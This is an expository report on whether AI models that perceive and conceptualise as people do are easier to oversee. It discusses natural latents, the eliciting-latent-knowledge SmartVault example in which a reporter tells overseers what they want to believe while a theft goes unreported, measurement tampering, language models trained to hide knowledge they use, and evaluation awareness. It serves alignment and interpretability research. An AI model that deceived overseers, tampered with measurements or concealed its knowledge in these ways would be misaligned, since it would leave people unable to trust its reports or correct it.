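Take a bicycle that is red or blue with equal odds, and two small patches of a photograph of it. Each patch shows the right colour 99% of the time, and the errors in the two patches are unrelated. Before looking, Alice has one bit of uncertainty about the colour. After seeing one patch, she has

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 = 0.08 bits.

To make the example more realistic, let each patch also have an even chance of containing a scratch, independently of everything else. Alice could then use several different latents.

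| Alice's latent | Dependence left unexplained (bits) | Uncertainty left by the less informative patch (bits) | Natural? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0 | 0.08 | Approximately |
| Colour, and whether the first patch is scratched | 0 | 1.08 | No |
| Nothing at all | 0.86 | 0 | No |

Mediation requires the latent to hold everything that the patches share, and redundancy requires it to hold only what they share. Colour comes close to meeting both conditions.

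Bob may have a much richer latent that covers the make, frame and age of the bicycle. As long as it fully explains how the patches are related, it leaves at most 0 + 2 × 0.08 = 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the colour, roughly as much as a source that is correct about 98% of the time.

Now suppose Bob has only a greyscale camera, and the red and blue paints are equally bright. His patches look the same whatever the colour, so the full bit of uncertainty about the colour remains. The theorem doesn't apply, because Bob makes no predictions about coloured patches, so the agents can't agree on them. They may still agree about the greyscale patches, and the guarantee would then apply to a natural latent over those patches, such as how dark the paint is.

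A model with a colour camera can fail in the same way if it learned in training to ignore colour. If it treats the colour of each patch as a separate coin toss, it predicts that the two patches will match half the time, but they match 98% of the time. Its latent leaves 0.86 bits of the dependence between the patches unexplained. The formula then gives 0.86 + 0.16 = 1.02 bits, which is more than the uncertainty Alice started with, so it guarantees nothing.

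Concepts can also fail to translate between agents whose predictions are close but not identical, which is the case *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* is about. Suppose a channel takes a million random bits as input (X₁) and produces an output (X₂). Alice is almost certain that the channel copies perfectly, so her natural latent is the whole message. Bob is almost certain that it outputs noise, so his natural latent is empty. If each gives the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion (2⁻⁵⁰), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is at most about 50 bits. That is tiny compared with a million bits, but their natural latents differ by the entire message.

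This weakness matters for very capable AI systems, which will often predict better than people and so disagree with them. But the theorem can still apply to any observables that people and the AI predict alike.

### How training decides which concepts a model keeps

Models often learn to ignore colour in self-supervised learning, which trains them on pictures without labels. In one widely used version, engineers make two altered copies, or views, of each picture, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. They train the model to give both views similar vectors, and they add an extra term to the training objective or use a set of contrasting pictures to stop the model from giving every picture the same vector.

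Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, worked out which information survives this training. They write a picture as *x* = f(*c*, *s*). The content *c* is whatever stays the same in both views, and the style *s* is whatever may change. The second view is then *x*′ = f(*c*, *s*′). In their main result, the model *g* minimises

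E‖g(*x*) − g(*x*′)‖² − H(g(*x*)),

where E stands for the average over pictures. The first term penalises differences between the vectors for the two views, and the second rewards the model for spreading its vectors out. The best possible model turns out to satisfy g(*x*) = h(*c*), where h is an invertible function. It keeps all the content and drops the style.

The proof has two parts. If the vector depended on some aspect of style, changing that aspect would move the vector and make the first term larger than zero. If the vector left out some of the content, adding that content would let the model spread its vectors further without increasing the first term.

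The result assumes unlimited data, perfect optimisation and a vector with exactly as many dimensions as the content. It also assumes that f is smooth and invertible and that every aspect of style has some chance of changing. Unlike much earlier work, it allows the underlying variables to depend on one another, and style can then be partly predicted from content. In simulations with independent variables, the trained vectors explained nearly all the variation in content but only 7% of the variation in style. When style depended on content, they explained 80% of the variation in style.

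The team then tested common alterations on computer-generated pictures of seven objects, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon. The table shows how well the trained vectors predicted several facts about each picture. For object type, it gives the share of correct predictions, where guessing would score 0.14. For the other facts, it gives the share of variation explained.

| How the two views differ | Type of object | Object's position | Object's hue | Background hue |
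|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Rotation of the picture | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Small crops and colours | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Changing the pictures' colours nearly erased hue from the model, while cropping them preserved hue but nearly erased position. Two models with the same design and the same pictures can therefore keep or lose the concept of colour, depending on which alterations engineers chose before training. Von Kügelgen and colleagues urge particular care in safety-critical uses such as medical imaging, where something engineers treated as style might matter to a diagnosis.

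In theory, every model in the experiment should have kept information about the type of object, because it never changed between views. But only the models trained on both crops and colour changes did so reliably. The others seem to have relied on shortcuts, such as the background hue when the views differed only by a crop.

Content in this sense satisfies the redundancy condition, since either view is enough to determine it, but it need not satisfy the mediation condition. If the two views differ only slightly in colour, their hues remain correlated, and content alone doesn't explain that correlation. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem may therefore not cover a model that keeps only content.

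Recovering every underlying variable separately takes much more than pairs of views. According to *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, one family of results requires at least one intervention on each variable, and natural pictures may have far too many variables for that. The paper therefore aims for weaker guarantees about particular concepts.

### What the guarantee needs from perception

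The theorem doesn't require human-like features or visual observables. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol tosses a biased coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then tosses it another 1,000 times. The second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, so knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. A program that reads the tosses as text satisfies the theorem's conditions just as well as a person who watches the coin.

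A natural latent determines which information two agents have in common, but each agent can weight that information differently. So the theorem doesn't require a model to share people's sense of similarity either. SigLIP may be an example, since it needed only a linear adjustment to agree well with people on broad similarities.

Perception also supplies many of the observables on which agents can agree, as the greyscale camera shows, and it affects how agents divide those observables. The theorem depends on a shared division. Erik and colleagues illustrate this with two particles that are always on the same side of a line. If X₁ and X₂ are the particles' positions, the side can be determined from either one, so it is redundant information. A physicist could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The side can't be determined from the distance,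 so the redundancy disappears, although both descriptions are correct and physicists use both. An AI that picks out the same objects and parts as people do would be more likely to divide a scene in the same way, so a perceptual match has some value even though it isn't part of the theorem.

Even if a translation is guaranteed to exist, it may be hard to find. Erik and colleagues give the example of a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A model that encoded the bicycle's colour with such a function would contain the information and still be unreadable. The result on views has the same limit, because the function h can be any smooth invertible scrambling of the content. Both results concern which information a model holds, but an engineer also needs to know how the model encodes it.

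The theorem also treats everything that two observables share as a single latent, whereas people divide the world into many separate concepts. The bicycle example yields "the colour of this bicycle", which is narrower than "red". *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* starts from this problem and asks what makes a marker's redness the same thing as a car's. It proves a theorem that might help, but leaves applying it to colour for later.

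*Condensation* introduces a related theory by Sam Eisenstat that handles separate concepts more directly. In this theory, a model has many latents, each tied to a particular group of observables. If two models organise their latents efficiently enough, the concepts in one correspond to the concepts in the other. *Condensation and Relevance* notes that this theory, like natural latents, starts from agreement on a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments.

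### Could harm or consent be a natural latent?

Erik and colleagues describe an especially fortunate possibility, in which human values are natural abstractions that most AI systems learn. Alignment would then mostly require pointing an AI at concepts it already has. Whether a concept such as harm is a natural abstraction of this kind depends on the observables.

Some kinds of harm look like promising candidates for natural latents. An X-ray, a weak grip and the patient's own account are each good evidence of a broken wrist, and once the fracture is known, each provides much less information about the others. Harm in general is a worse candidate. An X-ray can't detect a betrayed confidence, so no single kind of evidence works in every case. The same wound can also come from an attack or from an operation the patient asked for, so a natural latent over bodily evidence would be closer to "wound"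 than to "harm".

*Interpretation as Linear Transformation* (Amornbunchornvej, 2025) uses vectors to model how concepts can be lost between agents. A linear map carries one agent's concept to another, and the concept loses any part that lies in the map's null space, the set of vectors that the map sends to zero. For example, the first number in a vector could stand for bodily injury and the second for broken trust. If the receiving agent registers only injury, an assault by a friend, (1, 1), arrives as (1, 0), and a pure betrayal, (0, 1), arrives as (0, 0). This can happen even when both agents have the same evidence and reason perfectly. The model assumes that translation is roughly linear, and it doesn't identify which concepts a real AI would lose.

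Consent is harder because the evidence is weaker. Suppose half the people in a set of cases consented, and any one piece of evidence, such as a signature or a later statement, is right 80% of the time. One piece then leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Doubling that gives 1.44 bits, which is more than the one bit of uncertainty there was without any evidence, so the theorem guarantees nothing. In this example, each piece of evidence has to be right more than 89% of the time for the theorem to guarantee anything.

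Pooling evidence helps, as Wentworth and Lorell note for rolls of a die. If each observable combines five independent pieces of evidence, only 0.24 bits of uncertainty remain, and the bound falls to 0.47. But evidence of consent is often not independent. An employee who fears a manager may sign the form, act willing and later say that everything was fine. Consent alone doesn't explain why these match. A latent that explained the match would have to include the fear, which none of the evidence reveals, so redundancy would fail.

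Another option is to use people's verdicts as the observables. If two speakers judge the same cases and nearly always agree, then what they both call consent could be a natural latent over their judgments, and a language model that predicted those judgments well could share it without seeing anything. This works best for clear cases. Where people disagree about whether someone was too drunk or too young to consent, one speaker's verdict doesn't determine the other's, so the redundancy condition fails where guidance is most needed. Verdicts also depend on what the speakers know. If both have been deceived about a case, the latent captures their shared mistake, a problem that research on eliciting latent knowledge addresses.

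## Would shared perception make it easier to learn what an AI knows?

Even if an AI's concepts can be translated into human ones, people may not know how to do it. To use what the AI knows, they must train a system to translate, and the training may instead produce one that tells them what they already believe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem, known as ELK, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on alignment. They ask how to train an AI to report what it knows about events its overseers cannot see.

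### The SmartVault

The report's main example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. It has a camera and so many moving parts that no person could operate them all well, so an AI does. The AI's central part is a predictor, which takes the start of a camera video and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose videos they would like.

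Some actions lead to a video that looks fine but a bad outcome, such as replacing the diamond with a fake or putting a picture in front of the camera. The predictor can only predict such a video correctly if its internal state reflects the tampering. In that sense it knows the diamond is gone, while the people watching the video do not.

To extract this knowledge, engineers could add a reporter, an extra network output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They can train it only on questions whose answers they can check. So they let a weak AI whose every action people can understand run the vault, and reward the reporter for giving the answers that people give.

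This training could produce a direct translator, which finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. It could also produce a human simulator, which uses the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | In the training data? |
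|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

The two reporters give the same answers on all the training data, so they get the same score. If people mislabel a scene, the simulator scores higher because it copies the mistake.

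Harder training data helps only up to a point. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. A reporter that imitated an ordinary observer would fail on those scenes. A reporter that checked for every trick a person could think of would pass, but it would still miss a trick that relied on physics no person knows. Christiano and colleagues also consider giving people AI assistants to improve their understanding, but the reporter could then simulate the best-informed person available computing power can produce, and it would fail wherever that person would.

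### What the camera leaves out

The people and the predictor work from the same video. When it shows a diamond, the predictor can recognise it whether its vision is human-like or very different. The predictor also infers from the actions what happened out of the camera's sight, which the people don't know. This gap is part of the example, so making the AI see pictures more as people do cannot close it.

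*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where perception does matter. A drone sends its operator a camera feed and the raw points from a laser scanner. The operator receives the same data as the drone but can't interpret the points, while the drone can use them to judge the shape and distance of objects. The drone knows more than the operator because its perception is unlike a person's. Limiting it to human-like perception would narrow this gap in knowledge by removing what the operator wants to know.

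### Why feedback is not enough

Friedl and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if an AI and its overseers share every concept. They describe the world as a set of variables linked by cause and effect, and assume that the AI's model contains exactly the variables people ask about. An answer is truthful if it gives a variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value the AI considers most probable, given what it observes. An AI that puts the chance of a theft at 70% is honest if it reports a theft, even if there was none.

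If an AI is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are also the true ones. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a good way to obtain honesty. But training can reward only what some evaluator judges to be true. Friedl and colleagues consider AIs that perform as well as possible however their environment changes, and they prove two results:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every such AI will give the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones.
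- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an AI that gives the evaluator's answers.

In one example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and every label is right. An AI trained on these labels may learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would think of it. The two predictions differ only when a fault is too subtle for the engineer to notice.

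The second result applies to training methods that don't favour one AI over another when both do equally well in training. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had suspected something similar when it announced a contest for solutions in *Prizes for ELK proposals*. It thought that better data would probably not be enough, and that a solution would probably have to take account of a model's internal structure as well as its behaviour. Favouring simple reporters is one way to do that, and it gives shared concepts a possible role.

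### How long is the translation?

Christiano and colleagues consider penalising complexity, so that training chooses whichever of two equally high-scoring reporters has the shorter description. At first this seems to favour the direct translator. The simulator has to describe how people think, including how their concepts relate and how they draw conclusions from a video. The translator only has to specify where to find each human concept in the predictor.

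The length of that specification depends on how the predictor represents the world. If it stores what is at each position in space, the translator needs only a short rule to say where the diamond is. The translator can search the positions for the diamond, then check whether that place is in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. If the predictor tracked molecules instead, the rule would also have to specify which arrangements of molecules are diamonds. A predictor that worked with atoms or physical fields would add further layers, each of which could make the rule longer.

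The report works this out for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in the example see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they think in terms of objects that stay still, flicker or move diagonally. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in an object. The simulator uses a description of how the objects behave, which grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is shorter, so the penalty selects the wrong reporter.

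Shared concepts could change the result, as in this example with made-up numbers. Suppose the reporter needs 50 human concepts, and the simulator takes 20,000 bits to describe. The translator needs 100 bits for each concept that has a close counterpart in the predictor and 2,000 bits for each one that doesn't.

| Concepts with a close counterpart | Direct translator (bits) | Human simulator (bits) | Penalty favours |
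|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 5,000 | 20,000 | Translator |
| 40 of 50 | 24,000 | 20,000 | Simulator |
| None | 100,000 | 20,000 | Simulator |

The middle row is the most relevant to perception. Diamonds, doors and people are visible things, and if a predictor represented them as people do, translating them would take few bits. But if ten less visible concepts, such as tampering or permission, remained hard to translate, they would take 20,000 bits by themselves, as many as the whole simulator. A perceptual match shortens the translation from 100,000 bits to 24,000, but the simulator is still shorter, so it still wins.

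The match would be more useful if the reporter had fewer questions to answer. Christiano and colleagues suggest training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. They expect the simulator to need nearly the whole human model even for that, while the translator needs only the concepts in the question. With the numbers above, the translator needs at most 2,000 bits for one concept, compared with 20,000 for the simulator. But they add that if the predictor is sufficiently large and unfamiliar, translating even one concept could take more bits than the simulator needs. A close counterpart for that concept in the predictor would rule this out.

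### When human-like perception helps the simulator

Shared perception could also reduce the computation the human simulator needs. The simulator must predict what a person would conclude from the video, and a predictor with human-like vision already does much of this when it interprets the first part. The reporter could reuse that process on the predicted second part and give the result as its answer.

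Suppose that specifying how to rerun the process takes 1,000 bits, and that finding each of the 50 concepts in its output takes another 40. Shared perception then lets both the translator and the simulator be specified in fewer bits, but the simulator takes only 3,000, while the translator needs 5,000 even when all the concepts have close counterparts.

This depends on whether it is easier to find out how things look than how they are. If each concept took 100 bits in both cases, the simulator would need 6,000 bits and the translator would still need fewer. For questions about tampering, how things look may well be easier to find, because the predictor's information about a hidden theft could be spread over many variables, while a visual system is built to produce judgments like "there seems to be a diamond". The translator also does better on a single question, where it needs 100 bits for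 one shared concept and the simulator needs 1,040.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that the simulator could also need less computation if the reporter reused the predictor's model of people. A good predictor needs such a model anyway, since people appear in the world it predicts. They think this reuse is almost inevitable if engineers train the predictor and the reporter together. In that case, the simulator could need little computation even if the predictor's vision were very unlike ours, so avoiding human-like perception would offer little protection.

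Language models may already be in this position. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that a model trained on human text learns people's compressed mental picture of the world, not the physical world itself. If so, a simulator starts with most of what it needs.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a setting in which engineers want to know what a human evaluator believed when giving feedback, so that they can correct for mistaken beliefs. The AI model they use for this should ideally miss whatever the evaluator misses. A simple linear map could then turn the model's beliefs into the evaluator's. In the SmartVault, the same property would give the simulator a short description.

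### The mismatches that worried ARC

ARC uses the term "ontology identification" for the part of ELK where the predictor's model of the world corresponds in some way to the human one, and the main difficulty is finding that correspondence. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether this part made up 50% or 5% of ELK's remaining difficulty.

The standard example is a physical mismatch, where people think in terms of solid objects and the AI in terms of atoms. The report uses this mismatch for simple examples but describes it as unlikely in practice, and says the translation would probably be relatively easy to identify if it did occur. Another possibility is an AI that predicts the distant future from unfamiliar principles of sociology, without representing what any individual believes or wants. The report presents messy mismatches as by far the most worrying, because much of the AI's thinking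 wouldn't divide into anything people would recognise as an abstraction. The AI might rely, for instance, on a tangle of correlations that captures real regularities but has no hierarchy.

Shared perceptual concepts would help most with the physical mismatch, which ARC considered unlikely. They would help little with the sociological mismatch, because an AI can recognise every face in a crowd without having a variable for what anyone wants. They might reduce the messy mismatch in the parts of a model that deal with visible things. But the odd-one-out scores from the AligNet experiments are based only on a model's vectors for whole pictures, so a high score doesn't show how tangled the rest of its computation is.

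Christiano and colleagues at ARC think that honest answers to plain questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room or whether people are alive and healthy, may be enough for safety. People who are safe can take their time over harder questions about what they value. Many of the plain questions are about visible things, so perception matters more if ARC is right.

To answer these questions, though, an AI has to know why a scene looks as it does. In one of the report's examples, a chair looks the same at 7:06 as at 7:05. Perhaps nobody touched it, or someone replaced it with an identical one. A figure on camera may be a person, a moving picture of a person or a machine built to look like one. These possibilities look alike to people by design, so an AI that judged only by visual similarity would group them together. The reporter needs access to concepts such as "the same object" and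 "a working camera", which are about what caused the picture.

A perceptual match early in training might make later translation easier. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes one prizewinning idea of this kind from ARC's 2022 contest. Engineers would train a series of reporters for increasingly powerful predictors. With a simple predictor, direct translation may be the easiest option to learn, and each later reporter would need only a small change. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that develops a second way of predicting the world, like one that tracks whole objects in the Game of Life and later starts tracking cells. The translator would need an entirely new part for the second method, and adding a human simulator might be a smaller change.

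Engineers could also try to make the predictor depend on human concepts. In another prizewinning proposal, the predictor describes a situation in human terms to a second AI that reasons as people do, and uses the reply. But the Alignment Research Center points out that a misleading description could still be useful to the predictor. It could describe an imaginary room with a computer in the corner, running a calculation that the predictor needs, and the second AI would do the calculation in order to understand the room. The predictor would then be using human concepts constantly, but its descriptions would have almost no connection with what was happening in the vault.

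### Interpretations that merely fit the answers

A reporter can also fail without simulating anyone, by interpreting the predictor's variables in a way that makes all the training answers correct even though the variables have nothing to do with the diamond.

Suppose a predictor has 1,000 yes-or-no variables that behave like coin tosses, and people have labelled 20 scenes. The chance that any one variable matches all 20 labels is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so probably none of them does. But a reporter may combine variables, for example by answering "yes" whenever an odd number of three chosen variables are on. There are about 166 million ways to choose three variables, and about 158 of them will match all 20 labels by luck, though each would do no better than a coin toss on the next scene.

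More labels would eliminate these accidental matches, but allowing more complicated combinations would create new ones. Christiano and colleagues see the same danger in reading a network's knowledge directly from its internal workings. If a human concept is a very complicated function of those workings, the structure researchers are looking for could easily come from the reporter instead of the network. This is a practical version of the problem with unrestricted mappings, which let researchers find almost any algorithm in a network.

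Shared concepts would make it easier to learn what an AI knows. If "diamond" has a close counterpart in the predictor, researchers can limit their search to simple interpretations, few of which will fit the labels by accident. A simple interpretation can still be wrong, since the predictor may also have a variable for whether a person would think there is a diamond. More labels of the same kind can't distinguish the two variables, because people label only scenes in which the two agree.

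### Reading knowledge out of real models

Experiments on real models have mostly used language models, and they show that models often hold information missing from their answers. Researchers commonly use a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a text) fitted to predict some fact. *Split Personality Training* (2026) recounts work by Mallen and Belrose on "quirky" language models, in which linear probes could recover correct answers even when the models' outputs were wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a similar result by Yuan and colleagues. A linear model could predict whether a language model's answer was correct from the language model's activations, while the confidence the language model stated in words gave almost no information about this.

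A linear probe is about as short as a translation can be, so these results suggest that some human concepts are easy to find in language models. *MechELK* (2026) combines several methods of finding and testing such information, and reports success in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. But researchers need the right answer to know that a model's answer is wrong, so this figure comes from questions that people can already answer, like those in the SmartVault's training data.

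Models can also hide what they know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but, when asked, denied knowing the user's gender. They then gave another language model various techniques for guessing the secret. The most effective techniques supplied the opening words of a reply and let the model continue, which could reveal the secret without any examination of the model's activations. This is encouraging for auditors of language models, but it only works if the model can put its knowledge into words, which a predictor trained only on video could not do.

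The closest thing to ARC's reporter is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found that oracles trained on a varied set of tasks matched or outperformed the best earlier methods on auditing tests. An oracle normally starts as a copy of the model it examines, so it begins with the same internal concepts, and its training only has to connect them to questions and answers.

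Even with that advantage, oracles have problems like those in the SmartVault. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that. Much like a human simulator, it would then draw its own conclusions from what an outsider could see instead of reporting the model's conclusions. A correct answer doesn't show which of these the oracle did. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* also cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

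*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. It distinguishes between whether a concept is present in a model's activations and whether an oracle can describe it. If an oracle didn't mention tampering, that would therefore be weak evidence that the model did not represent it.

Some of the concepts researchers look for have little to do with perception. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is being tested or is in real use. The researchers give the oracle activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network, and present the two options in both orders in case it favours the one it read last. A language model can learn what a test is from text, so a match in perception is neither available nor obviously needed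 here.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to get honest answers by changing the training instead of reading activations. It trains a model on feedback from evaluators of varying quality, tells the model which quality applies, and then, once the model is in use, asks for the answers an ideal evaluator would approve. ARC considered a similar idea among its prize entries and objected that the model might learn how the training labels were produced, and behave badly when told to expect an evaluator better than any that had produced them. Like the SmartVault's reporter, such a model could pass every test on questions its evaluators understood.

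All of these experiments use models trained on a great deal of human text, which is a favourable case for finding human concepts. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) is closer to the SmartVault, because it concerns AI systems that interfere with the measurements people use to check on them. Its suggestions for further work include training an AI to act in such a setting and measuring success more directly. To test the effect of perception, researchers could train two equally accurate video predictors that differed in how well they matched human similarity judgments. They could then give each a reporter and compare the reporters on thefts the camera did not show.

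## Can people inspect a model more easily when it sees as they do?

Overseers can also study a model without a reporter, by finding out what each part of it responds to. This should be easier if the model divides pictures much as people do. An inspector can easily name a part that responds to wheels, but not one that responds to a mixture of shadow, background and curved edges. Colin and three co-authors tested this idea on six vision models in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*.

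### Earlier tests on single neurons

A neuron is one of the numbers a network computes from its input, and it fires strongly when that number is high. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether neurons are easier to understand in larger and newer models. Participants saw nine pictures that made a neuron fire strongly and nine that made it fire weakly, then chose which of two new pictures would make it fire more strongly. The study collected more than 130,000 responses, covering 767 neurons or similar units in nine models.

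People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. They did no better with the newest models than with GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and no better with models that made more human-like decisions than with the others. Their understanding was also shallow, as their accuracy fell sharply when the two new pictures produced slightly less extreme responses.

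Colin and co-authors found a flaw in this task: people can succeed by elimination. If corn appears in the pictures that make a neuron fire weakly, a new picture of corn is probably the wrong answer, whatever the neuron responds to. The team repeated the task for two of the models but replaced the strongly firing pictures with ones that made the neuron fire moderately and revealed almost nothing about it. Without elimination, accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

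In the original study, ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32, with 83% against 80%. But ViT-B/32 scored further above these new baselines, by about 26 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50. The flaw also weakens the 2023 finding about human-like decisions, which relied on comparing raw scores between models.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are hard to interpret partly because they often respond to several unrelated things. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

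Suppose a network has two neurons and has to represent fur, grass and stripes. It could represent fur as (1, 0), grass as (0, 1) and stripes as (0.7, 0.7), so the first neuron fires for both fur and stripes. Someone inspecting the network who saw (0.7, 0.7) could read it as two features, some fur and some grass, or as one feature, stripes.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that looks for descriptions using few features. It converts a model's vector *x* into a much longer list *z* and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

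*z* = σ(W₁(*x* − *b*) + *c*), and *x* ≈ W₂*z* + *b*.

Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, *b* and *c* are fixed shifts, and σ sets most of the entries in *z* to zero. Training makes the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original while keeping few entries active. Researchers then treat each entry in *z* as one feature. Colin and co-authors gave most of their autoencoders 7,680 features, ten times the length of the model's vector, and allowed 38 to be active for each small patch of a picture.

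This training makes no use of human concepts, so the features it produces need not match them, as Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. An autoencoder may split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies, or merge two concepts that usually occur together. A general feature can also miss cases that more specialised features detect. Klotz and colleagues tested autoencoders on pairs of pictures that differed in a single attribute. Larger autoencoders matched human labels better overall, but their features tended to respond less reliably when the attribute changed.

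### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and co-authors wanted to compare features that play similar roles in different models. They took one ImageNet photograph from each of 559 broad classes and found the three features in each model that mattered most for classifying each photograph. This gave them between 545 and 1,305 different features per model.

Participants saw a computer-generated image that made a feature fire strongly, nine photographs that did the same, and heatmaps of where it fired in each photograph. In the pointing task, they clicked where they expected the feature to fire in a new photograph. A click where the feature's activity is average scores 50, and a click where it is strongest scores 100. If activity is below average at 70% of the pixels, a click on a pixel with stronger activity than 94% of the others scores 50 + 50 × (94 − 70) / (100 − 70) = 90.

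In the describing task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The team used CLIP to measure plausibility, which is how well each description fitted close-ups of the places where the feature fired. They also measured agreement, which is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. After quality checks, they had about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

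| Model and its training | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B: labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S: labelled photographs (smaller model) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP: images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3: images without labels | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP: images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
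| DINOv2: images without labels | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| Chance | 50 | 0.19 | – | – |

The last four models are foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many later uses. All four scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on pointing, plausibility and agreement. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) reports the same gap between supervised and foundation models.

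The size of the gap depends on how the heatmaps are made. When Colin and co-authors scored the same clicks against heatmaps made by another method, ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model shrank from 6.3 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The choice of features may also favour the supervised models, because the team picked features useful for sorting photographs into labelled categories, which those models learned to do.

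The autoencoders also add some uncertainty. When the team trained a second autoencoder for each model from a different random start, only about half of the features reappeared for CLIP and DINOv3, and 84% did for DINOv2. Counting only the features that reappeared changed no model's pointing score by more than 3.3 points, and both supervised models stayed ahead.

People were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, yet they pointed to those features least accurately and agreed least about what they were. Average confidence varied little between models, from 3.38 to 3.68, so it hardly tracked understanding. This is worrying for oversight, because an inspector who feels sure of having understood a model may be wrong.

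### Which kind of match goes with readable features

Colin and co-authors then looked for properties of the models that correlated with high scores. The table gives each property's correlation with pointing. The last column gives a rough 95% range for each correlation, calculated for this report with Fisher's transformation, a standard formula, to show how uncertain correlations from only six models are.

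| Property of the model | Correlation with pointing | p-value | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features fire in small areas (locality) | 0.91 | 0.011 | 0.38 to 0.99 |
| Coarse-grained match with people, THINGS | 0.84 | 0.036 | 0.09 to 0.98 |
| Coarse-grained match with people, Levels | 0.71 | 0.110 | −0.24 to 0.97 |
| Fine-grained match with people, Levels | 0.20 | 0.705 | −0.73 to 0.87 |
| Fine-grained match with people, NIGHTS | −0.41 | 0.418 | −0.92 to 0.60 |
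| Relies on the same image regions as people | 0.14 | 0.798 | −0.76 to 0.85 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | −0.48 | 0.333 | −0.93 to 0.54 |

These results support a limited version of the oversight claim. Models that sort things into broad categories as people do had features that people could interpret more easily. The study found no such link for models that match people's judgments of fine visual detail, or for models that rely on the same parts of a picture as people, which can still encode those parts in ways people don't recognise.

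Locality was the best predictor. People can more easily tell where to point when a feature fires only on a dog's ear than when it fires across half the picture. The pointing task might favour local features by design, since each person clicks on a single spot, but locality also correlated with the quality of written descriptions (0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement). DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on the pointing task.

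In their 2023 study, by contrast, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between how localised a neuron's activity was and how well people understood it. They compared individual neurons, whereas Colin and co-authors compared averages for whole models and used autoencoder features, so both results could be correct.

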